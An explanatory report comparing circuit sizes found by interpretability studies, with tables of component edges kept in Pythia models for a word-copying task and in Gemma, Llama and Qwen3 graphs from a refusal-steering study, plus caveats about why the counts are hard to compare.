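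The researchers looked for the edges that Pythia uses to copy a sequence of unrelated words. They removed an edge if replacing the information it carried changed the output by less than a chosen amount. The table gives averages over 15 circuits per model.

| Pythia model | Layers | Heads per layer | Possible edges | Share kept (measured) | Edges kept (derived) | Edges kept per component (derived) |
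| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 7.6 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 9.0 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 8.7 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 6.3 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 5.5 |

From the 70M model to the 410M model, the number of edges kept in the circuit rises almost ninefold, but the share kept falls sevenfold. This is because the number kept grows roughly in proportion to the number of components, while the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. The 1B model breaks the pattern because it has fewer layers and heads than the 410M model.

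The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of possible edges, but the larger model's circuit has 36% fewer. The researchers used a cut-off 2.5 times higher for the 1.4B model, and moving to the next cut-off up or down changed circuit sizes by a factor of two or three, so this isn't good evidence that wider models need smaller circuits.

The selected edges also vary between runs. When the researchers repeated the search with new words of similar frequency, two circuits shared about 89% of their edges in the 70M model but only 56% in the 1.4B model (calculated from their overlap scores, assuming circuits of equal size). The different circuits worked almost equally well on one another's inputs. A circuit's edge count in a larger model may therefore describe one of many workable sets of edges rather than a unique mechanism.

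In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) counted component edges in three other models. They added a vector to the residual stream to change whether a model refuses a request, then looked for the edges that carry the effect. Their graphs begin at the layer where they added the vector, so the totals don't cover the whole model.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
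| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers covered (derived) | 11 | 16 | 16 |
| Heads per layer | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Possible edges | 8,790 | 124,441 | 195,865 |
| Edges kept (approximate) | 900 | 13,500 | 16,100 |
| Share kept | 10% | 11% | 8% |

Here the share of possible edges kept stays fairly level, so the number kept rises with the number possible. Llama has only slightly more parameters than Gemma but keeps 15 times as many edges, largely because its graph has three times as many heads per layer. The Qwen3 graph covers the same number of layers as the Llama graph but has 57% more possible edges because it has more heads, and it keeps 19% more edges. Cheng and colleagues count the query, key and value inputs of a head separately, whereas each head in the Pythia graphs has a single input, so the two sets of totals aren't directly comparable.

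Comparing either set with feature edges is even harder. A component edge carries everything one component sends to another. The Pythia researchers keep or remove it at all token positions at once, so a longer prompt adds no edges. With ten active features per layer and token, one edge between two MLPs corresponds to as many as 1,000 feature edges on a ten-token prompt. A feature edge between different tokens instead corresponds to a chain of component edges, because it has to pass through at least one attention head.
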